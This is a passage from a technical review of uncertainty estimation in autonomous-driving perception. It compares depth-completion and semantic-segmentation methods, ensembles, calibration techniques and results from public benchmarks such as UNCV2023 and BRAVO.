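DFU's error grows by a factor of 4.6 and OMNI-DC's by a factor of 1.7. Depth Prompting, which was designed for different densities, has the lowest RMSE at 8 lines. OMNI-DC has the lowest mean absolute error there, 597 millimetres against 634, although it was not trained on KITTI.

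Extra points can also make depth predictions less accurate. Gregorek and colleagues trained one version of Marigold-SSD on images in which at most 0.5% of pixels had a depth value. On KITTI, where the share is several times higher, its RMSE was 4.070 metres, compared with 1.496 metres for the version trained with up to 5%. Anudeep found that one of the two tabular models in TabDepth had an RMSE of 2.19 metres on KITTI's validation images when it received all of the roughly 19,000 points, but 1.31 metres on random subsets of 2,000. A vehicle maker that upgrades the lidar would therefore have to test the network again.

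With dense lidar, a sophisticated network may improve little on simple interpolation. On the driving dataset DDAD, Gregorek and colleagues joined the usual 5,000 points into triangles and interpolated inside them, ignoring the photograph. The RMSE was 6.83 metres, compared with 6.52 for Marigold-SSD and 7.91 for a single run of Marigold-DC. Standard tests thus mostly reward interpolation, as *Extrapolation Matters* argues for KITTI. At 500 points, both strongly pretrained networks were well ahead of interpolation.

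### Wrong points and misaligned sensors

Zuo and colleagues tested the effect of random errors by replacing 5% or 10% of the input depths with arbitrary values. They averaged the results over four datasets, none of them from driving, and divided outdoor errors by five to match the indoor scale. With 10% of the depths replaced, OMNI-DC's RMSE rose by 9%, from 0.135 to 0.147. The RMSE of G2-MonoDepth, an earlier zero-shot network, rose by 27%, and that of OGNI-DC rose by 78%.

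They attribute OMNI-DC's robustness largely to its training data, and a smaller experiment on KITTI supports this. It also helps to separate the causes of the gap between rendered and real streets, which the 2019 comparison left mixed together. All versions trained on rendered images only, for a tenth of the normal schedule:

- With randomly scattered depth points, the RMSE on real KITTI images was 1,490 millimetres.
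- Adding simulated lidar lines and other realistic patterns reduced it to 1,402.
- Adding wrong points as well reduced it to 1,173.

The pattern of the points accounted for a 6% improvement, and training on wrong points for a further 16%. Some of the simulated errors were background points that landed on foreground objects, as happens in KITTI's raw scans. The networks in the 2019 study were trained on exact, randomly scattered points, so much of their error on KITTI may have come from the lidar input rather than the appearance of the images.

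Anudeep similarly found that TabDepth beat OMNI-DC on all 20 tests with simulated point patterns but did worse on real KITTI scans. A simple filter closed part of the gap, reducing the RMSE from 1,500 to 1,320 millimetres. It deletes any lidar point that is more than 10% deeper than another point in a small window around it, since such a point probably lies behind a foreground object. Anudeep traces most of the remaining gap to a small share of measurements that contradict the true depth, and finds them most harmful when they occur in clusters.

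These figures cover only the misalignment that KITTI's recording car already had, not misalignment from a loosened sensor mount. If the lidar turned by half a degree relative to the camera, every point in a KITTI image would shift by about six pixels, enough to move many of the points on a distant cyclist onto the road or the house behind. A network that checks each point against its neighbours would have trouble detecting this shift, because the neighbours would have moved too.

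### Night, rain and fog

Zuo and colleagues also tested zero-shot networks on DrivingStereo, a dataset of real drives sorted by weather. The table gives the RMSE in metres.

| Network | Sunny | Cloudy | Foggy | Rainy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGNI-DC | 3.77 | 3.90 | 3.76 | 5.73 |
| G2-MonoDepth | 3.01 | 3.05 | 3.13 | 2.81 |
| OMNI-DC | 2.77 | 2.74 | 2.74 | 2.65 |

OGNI-DC's error was 52% higher in rain than in sunshine, while OMNI-DC's was 4% lower. OMNI-DC's average absolute error, however, rose by 14% in rain and by 23% in fog. Errors at typical pixels grew, while the largest errors shrank a little. The weather groups contain different roads, so part of any difference may come from the scenes.

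The test is easier than driving in bad weather because the weather affected only the photographs. The 500 input points per image came from the reference depths. Real rain and fog also scatter laser light, so a lidar would miss some surfaces and detect others that don't exist. A car most needs an uncertainty estimate when the image is poor and the points are wrong.

At night the photograph is the weaker input. On the rendered night scenes of Carla-Night-DC, OMNI-DC had an RMSE of 10.1 metres, compared with 13.6 for OGNI-DC and 7.2 for LDCNet, which was trained on that dataset. OMNI-DC did better than LDCNet on scores that emphasise nearby surfaces. Zuo and colleagues report only depth accuracy in all of these conditions, so it is unknown whether the scale b that OMNI-DC predicts rises at night or in rain.

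### The nearest evidence from depth without lidar

The closest study of uncertainty in modern foundation models concerns depth from a single photograph. In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models in Monocular Depth Estimation*, Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025) combined Depth Anything V2 with five ways of estimating uncertainty, including MC dropout, a partial ensemble that duplicates only some of the network's layers, and fine-tuning with the Gaussian likelihood loss. They tested these on four varied datasets.

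They recommend the Gaussian loss. It gave reliable uncertainty estimates with about the same accuracy, training time and running time as the unmodified model. This is encouraging for depth completion, because the Large Depth Completion Model and TabDepth both use Depth Anything V2, and a variance output is easy to add to a network.

The study uses no lidar input, though, so different errors matter than in depth completion. A network given only a photograph can get the scale of the whole scene wrong and, for example, place every car 20% too far away. Lidar points remove most of that error, and the remaining errors are concentrated at object edges, around wrong points and in areas that no beam reaches. A variance output that works well for scale errors has not yet been shown to work for these. In Qu and colleagues' test with 50 points, the AUCE of a plain variance output nearly tripled, which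 suggests that such an output may become unreliable when the lidar fails.

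## Experiments on street-scene segmentation

Researchers have tested uncertainty estimates on much newer networks in segmentation than in depth completion. Four comparisons appeared between November 2025 and August 2026, and they seem to disagree about ensembles. One team's ensemble ranked errors best but was worse calibrated than a single network. Another team's ensemble caught far more errors in clear weather but was worse calibrated in rain. A third team advises starting without sampling. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team combined and how well calibrated its network was beforehand.

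### From wide filters to pretrained encoders

A segmentation network needs fine detail to place the edge of a lamp post, and a wide view to decide whether a grey patch is road, wall or the side of a lorry. Shrinking the image inside the network widens the view but blurs the edges. DeepLab, the family of networks that Gustafsson and colleagues used in 2019, widens the filters instead. An ordinary 3 × 3 filter covers nine neighbouring pixels, but if its weights are spaced 12 pixels apart, it spans 25 × 25 pixels with no extra parameters. DeepLab applies filters with several spacings in parallel and merges their outputs.

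SegFormer (2021) uses a transformer encoder, which cuts the image into patches and updates each patch with a weighted average over other patches, near or far. The weights depend on the patches' content. A small decoder then turns the result into classes.

Mask2Former (2022) produces a fixed number of soft outlines, called masks, and a set of class probabilities for each mask. A pixel's score for a class is the sum, over all masks, of the mask's probability for that class times the strength with which it covers the pixel. At the edge of the parked car, one mask might be 90% car and cover a pixel with strength 0.7, while another is 95% road with strength 0.4. The pixel then scores 0.63 for car and 0.38 for road. This design represents uncertainty about an object's class separately from uncertainty about its boundary.

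The latest step is to add a small decoder to the encoder of a foundation model. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) learned to outline objects from over a billion masks on 11 million images, and SAM2 extended it to video. DINOv2, also from Meta, learned from images without labels. None of the studies below includes DINOv3, its 2025 successor.

The table shows accuracy on Cityscapes. The last two rows come from *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (Landgraf, Hillemann and Ulrich, 2025), and the others from *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, 2026).

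| Network | mIoU |
|---|---|
| U-Net++ | 75.5% |
| SegFormer, smallest version | 76.2% |
| SAM2 encoder, smallest version, with a small decoder | 76.6% |
| DeepLabV3+ | 79.6% |
| SegFormer, largest version | 82.4% |
| SAM2 encoder, large version, with a small decoder | 82.4% |
| Mask2Former | 83.3% |
| DINOv2 encoder, half of the labels | 84.6% |
| UniMatchV2: the same encoder, with the other images unlabelled | 84.8% |

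The top score in these studies is about 85%, roughly five points above DeepLabV3+. Pretraining helps most when labels are scarce. With a thirtieth of the labels, or about 100 images, the DINOv2 network reached 78.8%.

### More accurate networks, no better warnings

Higher accuracy has not brought better uncertainty estimates. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) tested networks trained on Cityscapes on two other sets of real street scenes. One came from Hyderabad, Bangalore and their outskirts, and the other, ACDC, shows fog, rain, snow and night. From Cityscapes to ACDC, the error in mIoU (1 − mIoU) roughly tripled for older networks and only doubled for newer ones, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose about 40-fold for all of them.

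The newer networks were not consistently better at giving wrong pixels lower confidence than right ones either. The older networks did this better on Cityscapes, and the newer ones on ACDC. A small, old network with 18 layers was best at recognising that a whole image came from unfamiliar surroundings, presumably because networks that perform well in such surroundings also treat them as more familiar.

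Landgraf, Hillemann and Ulrich found a similar trade-off in 2025 when they tested UniMatchV2. This training method has a network label a slightly altered copy of an unlabelled image, then trains it to give the same labels to heavily altered copies. UniMatchV2 raised mIoU at every share of labelled images. They also combined mIoU, calibration and the two probabilities that Mukhoti and Gal proposed into one score, using a harmonic mean so that a single poor value pulls the score down. On Cityscapes, the larger DINOv2 network trained only on labelled images had the best combined score at every share.

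In one validation image, a region in the centre has no reference label. The network trained only on labels produced a messy result there with high uncertainty, while UniMatchV2 marked several people with low uncertainty. The prediction looks plausible, so the people may be real. But a network that trains on its own predictions learns to reproduce them, which is probably one reason its mistakes tend to have low uncertainty.

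### Four methods on a SAM2 network

In the 2026 study, Landgraf and colleagues tested four ways of estimating the uncertainty of a network with a foundation-model encoder. They attached a small decoder to the smallest SAM2 encoder and trained every version for 100 epochs. They chose the small encoder because computing power was limited, but checked that larger ones followed the same trends. Their baseline was the entropy of the plain network's softmax probabilities.

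Test-time augmentation runs one network, without retraining, on several altered copies of an image, here flipped and rescaled ones. It then reverses the alterations in the outputs and averages the class probabilities. If the network labels a cyclist "rider" in the photograph and "person" in its mirror image, the average spreads the probability over both classes. Landgraf and colleagues also turned images upside down, which worked best, although they warn that this can exaggerate uncertainty because streets never look like that.

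For MC dropout, they ran the network ten times with a fifth of the values in its dropout layers switched off.

A sub-ensemble has one encoder, usually the larger part of the network, and several decoders. The encoder runs once per image, and all the decoders use its output. The experiments used ten decoders with different random initial weights. Each training batch updated only one of the ten, which makes the decoders more diverse.

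Evidential learning needs only one run. For each of C classes the network outputs an amount of evidence e, which is zero or more. The class probabilities and the uncertainty u are

p(class c) = (e_c + 1) / S and u = C / S, where S = Σ (e_k + 1), summing over all classes k.

With three classes and no evidence, each class has a probability of 33% and the uncertainty u is 1. Evidence of 17 for road alone gives road 90%, with u = 0.15. Evidence of 9 each for road and pavement gives them 48% each, with u = 0.14. The method can therefore distinguish a pixel with no evidence from one with plenty of conflicting evidence. The training loss penalises evidence for wrong classes. Accuracy dropped drastically when one output head predicted both the classes and the evidence, so Landgraf and colleagues used a separate head for each.

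The next table gives their results on Cityscapes. They counted a pixel as uncertain if its entropy was above the median for its image.

| Method | mIoU | ECE | Wrong pixels marked uncertain | Certain pixels that are right | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 76.6% | 0.95% | 76.2% | 92.6% | 59 ms |
| Test-time augmentation | 76.8% | 1.76% | 81.3% | 94.3% | 203 ms |
| MC dropout, ten runs | 76.1% | 1.30% | 80.2% | 93.5% | 656 ms |
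| Sub-ensemble, ten decoders | 74.4% | 0.65% | 91.7% | 96.9% | 315 ms |
| Evidential learning | 70.8% | 4.97% | 51.1% | 84.4% | 73 ms |

The sub-ensemble was clearly the best at finding errors. It missed 8% of the wrong pixels, compared with 24% for the plain network, but its mIoU was 2.1 points lower and it took more than five times as long.

Ensembles usually raise mIoU, so the drop is unexpected. The training schedule is a likely cause. If ten decoders take turns during 100 passes through the data, each gets only about ten passes' worth of updates. Longer training might recover the accuracy, but it might also make the decoders more alike.

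The median threshold makes the percentages look better than they would in a car, because it marks half of every image as uncertain, even images with no errors. Marking pixels at random would catch 50% of the wrong ones, so evidential learning, at 51%, did no better than chance. The percentages show how well each method ranks pixels by uncertainty, but a car could not drive usefully if it slowed down for half of every image.

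If exactly half of the pixels are certain, the two probabilities together imply that the plain network misclassified about 15% of pixels, which is high for this mIoU. Perhaps the calculation counted pixels without a valid reference label as errors. In that case, part of the sub-ensemble's lead comes from regions such as the recording car's own bonnet, where a warning is of little use.

On an Nvidia A100 data-centre graphics card, one encoder and one decoder took 59 milliseconds to run, and one encoder and ten decoders took 315. Each decoder therefore takes roughly 28 milliseconds and the encoder roughly 31, so five decoders with one encoder would need around 170. With a larger encoder, the extra decoders would add proportionally less to the running time.

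MC dropout was slowest because it ran the whole network ten times. The only dropout layer the paper describes is in the last stage. If nothing before that layer is random, engineers could speed it up by computing the earlier stages once and repeating only the last one.

Evidential learning was fast but had the worst scores in every other column, perhaps partly because of the number of classes. With 19 classes, the formula gives a class 99% probability only once its evidence reaches about 1,780, and the squared-error loss that Landgraf and colleagues used has little effect on predictions that are already nearly right.

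The ranking of the methods changed on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor photographs. The plain network had the best mIoU and marked the most errors, but it had the worst ECE, 16.8%, which test-time augmentation cut to 3.0%. Landgraf and colleagues urge caution with these results because every method's mIoU was below 44%.

### Artificial rain and fog

They then tested the same networks, without retraining, on Cityscapes images with the heaviest available settings of artificial rain and fog.

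| Method | Rain: mIoU | Rain: ECE | Rain: errors marked | Fog: mIoU | Fog: ECE | Fog: errors marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 46.7% | 5.1% | 80.9% | 54.0% | 3.1% | 80.1% |
| Test-time augmentation | 49.0% | 0.8% | 83.9% | 56.5% | 7.5% | 77.4% |
| MC dropout | 49.4% | 5.3% | 78.3% | 54.5% | 5.7% | 81.4% |
| Sub-ensemble | 45.7% | 7.1% | 83.2% | 51.1% | 4.8% | 89.5% |
| Evidential learning | 40.9% | 12.2% | 75.1% | 51.0% | 14.3% | 67.1% |

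Rain lowered the plain network's mIoU by 30 points. The sub-ensemble's advantage in marking errors was 15 points in clear weather, nine in fog and two in rain. Its calibration was worse than the plain network's in both rain and fog. These results would be expected if the damage happens in the encoder, because all ten decoders receive the same distorted features and can disagree only about how to interpret them. Separately trained networks would each compute their own features, but Landgraf and colleagues didn't test any, so this explanation remains a guess.

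Test-time augmentation gave the most erratic results. Its ECE was by far the lowest in rain but more than twice the plain network's in fog. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the results don't show which occurred in fog. An engineer who tested only in rain would have had good reason to choose this method, despite its poor calibration in fog.

### Thirty-nine ways of sampling

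Smith and Ferrie (*U-SEG*, 2026) studied how far such results carry over across networks and datasets. They used Mask2Former with three encoders: ResNet50 (a convolutional network), Swin-B (a transformer) and DINOv2. They trained on Cityscapes and on VIPER, a set of rendered street scenes.

Smith and Ferrie drew samples from three sources: up to ten runs of MC dropout, mirrored or rescaled copies of the image, and up to five earlier frames of the same video, shifted to line up with the current one. Including combinations of these and the plain network, they tested 39 set-ups of up to 20 samples. They call all of these ensembles, but they didn't test separately trained networks.

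Averaging several outputs of Mask2Former takes an extra step because its masks have no fixed order. The same car might be mask 4 in one sample and mask 21 in the next. Smith and Ferrie match each mask with the most similarly shaped mask in the next sample before averaging.

They scored each set-up on three purposes: finding images the network segmented badly, finding images containing an unfamiliar object, and calibration. They compared each set-up with the best result the plain network could achieve with the same parameters. For the first two purposes, they tried up to 11 ways of computing uncertainty and kept the best one for each set-up. Those results are best cases, because a vehicle maker would have to choose a method in advance.

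Results ranged from an improvement of around 75% to a loss of 100%, a doubling of the error. The worst losses were in the calibration of panoptic segmentation, a harder task in which the network must also tell individual cars apart. No pairing of dataset and encoder gave a repeatable improvement. Mixing several sources of samples helped the calibration of ordinary segmentation but otherwise mostly performed like an average of its parts, and test-time augmentation alone was often enough.

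Earlier video frames seemed excellent for detecting unfamiliar objects, but Smith and Ferrie themselves call this partly an artefact. The test images had objects added only to the current frame, so the earlier frames differed from it exactly where those objects were. On a real road, a sofa in the lane would already have been visible a few frames before.

They also tested networks trained on Cityscapes on VIPER, and vice versa. The datasets have different classes, which makes the test a little less strict. VIPER has no bicycle class, so they left bicycles out of the scoring, and they counted riders as persons. The sampling methods compared with the plain network about as they had before, but absolute quality fell sharply. For example, if a network's ECE rises from 2% to 20% on unfamiliar streets, a method that removes a quarter of the error still leaves 15%.

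The study also provides evidence against trading accuracy for better uncertainty estimates. When set-ups were ranked by how well they found badly segmented images, the ranking largely followed accuracy, since a less accurate network makes more mistakes that a filter has to catch. A loss of two points of mIoU, as in the SAM2 sub-ensemble, is therefore harmful for some uses.

The evidence on DINOv2 is weaker. Mask2Former reached only 75.2% mIoU on Cityscapes with this encoder, compared with 77.4% with the much older ResNet50. Smith and Ferrie tried several training recipes without success and attribute the result to the lack of variety in Cityscapes and VIPER. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the 78.8% that Landgraf, Hillemann and Ulrich obtained from the same family of encoders with about 100 labelled Cityscapes images. The training recipe or the combination with Mask2Former seems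 a more likely cause, so U-SEG may understate what foundation models can do.

Smith and Ferrie recommend first deploying a plain network in a setting where errors do no harm, then adding samples only where a realistic test shows a gain. They do, however, report double-digit percentage improvements from sampling under the right conditions.

### Ensembles of separate networks

Two other teams trained their ensemble members separately. Lafage and colleagues used U-Nets, an older design that passes fine detail directly from encoder to decoder, on the driving dataset MUAD. The table shows averages over three runs. The fourth column gives the share of the remaining pixels that are wrong after discarding the least confident fifth, and the last gives the false positive rate for out-of-distribution pixels at a 95% true positive rate.

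| Method | mIoU | ECE | Errors left | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain U-Net | 71.6% | 0.51% | 1.20% | 57.2% |
| MC dropout, ten runs | 68.8% | 1.52% | 1.72% | 49.3% |
| Packed ensemble | 71.9% | 1.91% | 1.19% | 53.0% |
| Four separate networks | 74.9% | 1.58% | 0.93% | 51.4% |

The four networks were the most accurate and ranked errors best, but their ECE was three times that of a single network. Lafage and colleagues attribute this to the altered images used in training, which can make each network less confident. Averaging then lowers confidence further than it should. Smith and Ferrie did not see this effect with their own sampling methods. They note that an earlier paper found it with Mixup, which blends two training images into one, and say it may be specific to that technique.

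The packed ensemble fits four small networks into one, with a quarter of the parameters of four full ones. It gained almost nothing over the plain network except on unfamiliar objects. MC dropout was less accurate than the plain network, worse calibrated and worse at ranking errors. It too was better only on unfamiliar objects, and even there it raised false alarms on nearly half of all ordinary pixels.

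Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, trained five nnU-Nets, a network design from medical imaging. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is never lower than IoU for the same class. One network reached 71.7% on Cityscapes. Averaging the class probabilities of all five raised this to 78.1%, and averaging their raw scores before the softmax raised it to 79.4%.

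Averaging raw scores produces more confident results than averaging probabilities. In the earlier example, two networks give road 95% and 40%, with the rest on pavement, so their probabilities average 67.5% road. Averaging their scores and then applying softmax gives 78%, because an extreme score affects the average more than an extreme probability, which can't go above 100%.

Ensembles improved calibration only modestly. ECE fell from 6.3% for a single network to 4.4% when the ensemble averaged probabilities and 5.8% when it averaged scores. Kirscher and colleagues conclude that ensembles improve segmentation but don't reliably fix calibration.

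### One fitted number

Temperature scaling, a much simpler correction, did better. It divides all class scores by a single number T before the softmax step. Engineers choose T using a few labelled images that the network did not train on. With T = 2, scores of 4, 3 and 0 for road, pavement and car become 2, 1.5 and 0, and the probabilities change from 72%, 27% and 1% to 57%, 35% and 8%. The most probable class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

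Kirscher and colleagues fitted T on 50 clean Cityscapes images and found that results were already fairly stable with 25. They then tested the corrected ensembles on other Cityscapes images, and on copies of them with strong noise, blur, brightness changes, compression or artificial haze.

| | Dice, clean | ECE, clean | ECE, clean, with T | ECE, corrupted | ECE, corrupted, with T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
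| One network | 71.7% | 6.3% | Not reported | 15.3% | Not reported |
| Five, averaged probabilities | 78.1% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 8.7% | 6.2% |
| Five, averaged scores | 79.4% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 12.4% | 7.1% |

On clean images, a single fitted temperature removed about three quarters of the ensemble's calibration error. On corrupted images it removed between a quarter and a half, and the remaining ECE was five or six times as high as on clean images. The 2023 study found the same weakness on real roads, where a temperature fitted on Cityscapes brought only marginal gains in India or in bad weather. The Cityscapes images don't show how overconfident a network will be at night.

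That study had better results with local temperature scaling, in which a small extra network predicts a separate T for every pixel. The method markedly reduced ECE on ACDC, even though the network was not trained on any ACDC images. The advantage was small in the 2026 experiments. On strongly corrupted images, the best local version had an ECE of 6.3%, compared with 7.1% for a single T on the same averaged scores. The kinds of shift differ, and the extra network may be able to use more information from real night scenes than from images with added noise.

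More flexible corrections can make the segmentation worse. Matrix scaling, for example, fits 420 parameters to the same 50 images and can change a pixel's predicted class. It did so for 3.8% of the pixels, and the ensemble's Dice score fell from 79.4% to 73.4%. Half of these changes made a correct prediction wrong, and fewer than a third corrected a wrong one.

The class chosen by such methods can also depend on an arbitrary offset in the scores. Adding the same amount to all scores leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so scores of 4 for road, 3 for pavement and 0 for a third class mean the same as 14, 13 and 10. But if a correction multiplies the pavement score by 1.1, road still wins in the first case, by 4 to 3.3, while pavement wins in the second, by 14.3 to 14. Kirscher and colleagues found that this offset varies considerably from place to place within an image. Removing this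 dependence from matrix scaling reduced its ECE from 4.5% to about 3.5%, still three times that of plain temperature scaling. Their versions that can't change the winning class kept the ensemble's accuracy, but their ECE was no lower than that of temperature scaling.

### When several networks are worth running

The four recent studies use the word "ensemble" for different things. Lafage and Kirscher each trained whole networks separately and found large gains in accuracy. Landgraf's ten decoders share an encoder and probably a training budget meant for one, and accuracy fell. Smith and Ferrie's samples all come from one trained network, so their advice to start without sampling offers little guidance on separately trained networks.

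Averaging probabilities lowers confidence, so it improves the calibration of overconfident networks but can worsen that of others. The table lists ECE before and after combining for the versions that average probabilities.

| Combined parts | Test images | ECE, one network | ECE, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four U-Nets | MUAD | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Ten decoders | Cityscapes | 0.95% | 0.65% |
| Ten decoders | Cityscapes with fog | 3.1% | 4.8% |
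| Ten decoders | Cityscapes with rain | 5.1% | 7.1% |
| Five nnU-Nets | Cityscapes | 6.3% | 4.4% |
| Five nnU-Nets | Corrupted Cityscapes | 15.3% | 8.7% |

Among the separately trained networks, the well-calibrated U-Nets got worse and the overconfident nnU-Nets got better. The ten decoders don't fit this pattern, perhaps because they share an encoder. Values in different rows are only roughly comparable. For instance, Kirscher and colleagues computed ECE for each image before averaging and used 20 classes instead of the usual 19.

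Ensembles of separate networks improved both accuracy and ranking in the two studies that measured both, while Kirscher's results support them on accuracy alone. Calibration is a poor reason to use an ensemble, because fitting a single temperature improves it more with almost no extra computation. A fair comparison would therefore be against a plain network with a fitted temperature. The 2019 comparison by Gustafsson and colleagues did not include one, and neither Lafage nor Kirscher reports one for street scenes.

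Lafage and colleagues compared a single network with an ensemble on ordinary photographs, using a transformer that names the main object in each image. After temperature scaling, the two had the same ECE. The ensemble was still more accurate, at 82.2% to 80.7%, and its area under the risk-coverage curve was 4.4%, compared with 5.0% for the single network. If street scenes behave the same way, running several networks would reduce mistakes and rank the remaining ones somewhat better. This advantage has not been tested in real night or rain conditions for separately trained networks. The 2023 study used real bad weather but no ensembles, and Kirscher and colleagues tested ensembles only on artificial corruption.

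## Public challenges with bad weather and unknown objects

In most published experiments on uncertainty, the same people design the method, choose the test images and compute the scores. In a public challenge, the organisers choose the images, withhold the reference labels and score every entry with the same program, so entrants cannot pick the version of ECE that suits their own network.

Public challenges are less controlled than experiments designed to compare methods. Gustafsson and colleagues compared ensembles and MC dropout on networks of the same design, so they could attribute most of the difference to the method. Two challenge entries usually differ in encoder, decoder, training schedule and confidence formula at once. Teams also adapt their entries to the score that decides the ranking, and with enough submissions they can do so without seeing the labels.

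### Real fog, rendered fog and inserted objects

ACDC has 4,006 real street images in fog, night, rain and snow, labelled with the 19 Cityscapes classes. Such images are rare and slow to label. Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) estimate in *MUAD* that labelling one takes about 3.3 hours, roughly twice as long as a finely annotated Cityscapes image. SegmentMeIfYouCan has real photographs of out-of-distribution objects on or near roads. It is much smaller, with 100 images in one part and 327 in another.

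Researchers cannot vary the fog in a real photograph, which makes it hard to measure how uncertainty responds to worse conditions. Franchi and colleagues therefore rendered MUAD, a set of 10,413 street images, with a simulation that models light up to the camera sensor. The 3,420 training images show only normal weather. The 6,501 test images include medium and heavy rain, snow and fog, and about a third of all images show night scenes. Nine kinds of object, including trains, bicycles, cows and rubbish bags, appear only in the test images, so a network should be uncertain about them.

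The table gives some of their results in normal, medium and heavy weather, without unknown objects. The SegFormer is the smallest version.

| Network | mIoU, normal | mIoU, heavy | ECE, normal | ECE, medium | ECE, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | 68.9% | 22.5% | 1.4% | 32.4% | 45.7% |
| DeepLabV3+, MC dropout | 65.3% | 27.7% | 1.7% | 25.9% | 38.5% |
| DeepLabV3+, ensemble | 69.8% | 23.9% | 1.3% | 24.4% | 45.0% |
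| SegFormer | 69.0% | 30.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 24.0% |
| SegFormer, MC dropout | 68.6% | 26.6% | 1.2% | 7.6% | 15.9% |

Every network was well calibrated in normal weather but badly calibrated in heavy weather. The DeepLabV3+ ensemble reduced calibration error by a quarter at the medium level but barely reduced it at the heavy level, where MC dropout did better. This reverses the 2019 ranking, but even MC dropout's error of 38.5% is too high to be useful in a car. The table omits the SegFormer ensemble because its published mIoU and ECE in heavy weather have the same digits, so one of them is probably a misprint.

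Bad weather also makes unknown objects harder to detect. The single DeepLabV3+ detected them with an AUROC of 0.86 in normal weather, 0.63 in medium weather and 0.60 in heavy weather (0.5 is chance). Testing bad weather and unknown objects separately would therefore overstate how well a network handles them together.

### A contest ranked by a single score

A public contest in 2023 used the MUAD images. In *The Robust Semantic Segmentation UNCV2023 Challenge Results*, Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2023) report 73 registered teams and more than 700 submissions, 19 of which appear in the final ranking. Teams uploaded a class map and a confidence map for each image. The organisers computed five scores but ranked entries by only one, the AUROC for unknown objects.

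| Place | AUROC | AUPR | Ordinary pixels flagged at 95% detection | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9516 | 0.605 | 17.2% | 48.9% |
| 2 | 0.9515 | 0.638 | 15.0% | 51.2% |
| 3 | 0.9149 | 0.607 | 22.3% | 53.4% |
| 5 | 0.8510 | 0.444 | 39.8% | 64.5% |
| 17 (organisers' baseline) | 0.7337 | 0.179 | 52.5% | 36.9% |

The first-place entry beat the second by 0.0001 on the deciding score but did worse on the other three scores in the table. It has no ECE because its confidence values were not on the usual scale.

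The winning team, from Xidian University, noticed that its networks' mIoU rose during training while their AUROC for unknown objects fell, so it built the class map and the confidence map separately. For the class map, it trained three networks for a long time and took a majority vote. For the confidence map, it trained the same three designs only lightly, to keep them sensitive to unfamiliar objects, and merged their outputs with hand-made rules. Under one rule, if more than half of the pixels in a connected region of low confidence were below 0.4, the whole region received the lowest value found in it.

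That is a sensible approach, since the contest ranked entries on unknown-object detection, but the confidence map no longer describes confidence in the accompanying class map. In a car, a low value would mean that the pixel may belong to an unknown object and would give little information about whether its predicted class is right.

Several teams also added artificial rain, snow or darkness to their training images because they knew the test contained them. A vehicle maker would do the same, but it can't know every condition in advance. According to the contest's CodaLab page, *MUAD Uncertainty Estimation for Semantic Segmentation Challenge @ICCV2023* (2023), the organisers planned to release the test labels afterwards. Scores obtained after such a release are weaker evidence than those from the contest.

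### The BRAVO index

The BRAVO challenge of 2024 scored known classes and unknown objects separately and then combined the two. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, report nearly 100 submissions. The test images came from ACDC, SegmentMeIfYouCan and four sets of altered Cityscapes validation images:

- 500 images with artificial raindrops on the lens;
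- 308 with artificial light flares;
- 656 with inserted objects of 26 unknown kinds;
- 329 with a random background in place of the real one.

In one track, teams could train only on Cityscapes, and in the other they could combine it with six more driving datasets, two of them rendered. The rules banned using generative models to make extra training images and required teams to publish their models.

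The known-class score combines mIoU, ECE and four measures of how well confidence separates correctly labelled pixels from wrong ones. It excludes pixels covered by an unknown object or by the brightest part of a flare. The unknown-object score combines three measures of how well low confidence identifies the pixels of unknown objects.

Both scores are harmonic means, and the BRAVO index is the harmonic mean of the two. For scores a and b it is

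2ab / (a + b),

which lies closer to the lower one. An entry called PhyFea, for example, scored 66.3 on known classes and 22.5 on unknown objects. The ordinary average would be 44.4, but its index was 33.6. That put it below the organisers' unmodified SegFormer, at 47.1, although SegFormer's known-class score was 21 points lower.

| Entry | Training data | Index | Known classes | Unknown objects |
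|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with a linear decoder | Cityscapes | 77.9 | 69.8 | 88.1 |
| InternImage-OOD | Several datasets | 62.6 | 69.3 | 57.1 |
| PixOOD with a DeepLabV3 network | Cityscapes | 61.2 | 58.7 | 64.0 |
| Ensemble of three networks | Cityscapes | 61.1 | 64.3 | 58.2 |
| PixOOD | Several datasets | 60.8 | 52.3 | 72.7 |
| Ensemble | Several datasets | 58.8 | 64.5 | 54.0 |
| SegFormer (baseline) | Cityscapes | 47.1 | 45.3 | 49.2 |

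The winning entry, from Eindhoven University of Technology, was very simple. A single linear layer turns the DINOv2 encoder's output for each image patch into 19 class scores, and interpolation enlarges the result to full size. The team trained the whole network on Cityscapes and used ordinary softmax confidence, with no ensemble, dropout or temperature scaling.

The official table shows one entry per team and gives the winner a lead of 16.7 points in its track. *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2024), the winners' own paper, also lists a rival entry that combined several specialist models and scored 67.8, which was 10.1 points behind the winner.

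### Where the winner's lead came from

On known classes, the best DINOv2 variant scored 70.8, barely ahead of an older network, HMSA. A team from McGill University used HMSA as a component, and it scored 70.6 on its own. But on unknown objects, HMSA scored 24.2 and the winner scored 88.1.

The results on the separate image sets follow the same pattern. On the real objects in SegmentMeIfYouCan, the winner scored 89.9 and the best entry from any other team scored 74.9. An entry called Model selection beat every DINOv2 variant on artificial raindrops and flares, but on ACDC's real bad weather it scored 66.6 and the best DINOv2 variant scored 69.4.

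Kerssies and colleagues varied one part of their network at a time, which was the closest thing to a controlled experiment in the challenge. Replacing DINOv2 with an encoder of the same size pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet dataset lowered the index from 69.9 to 54.1 and mIoU from 66.5% to 44.9%. However, ECE improved from 2.5% to 1.7%, so the much less accurate network was better calibrated. Kerssies and colleagues could not explain why all their ECE values were so low.

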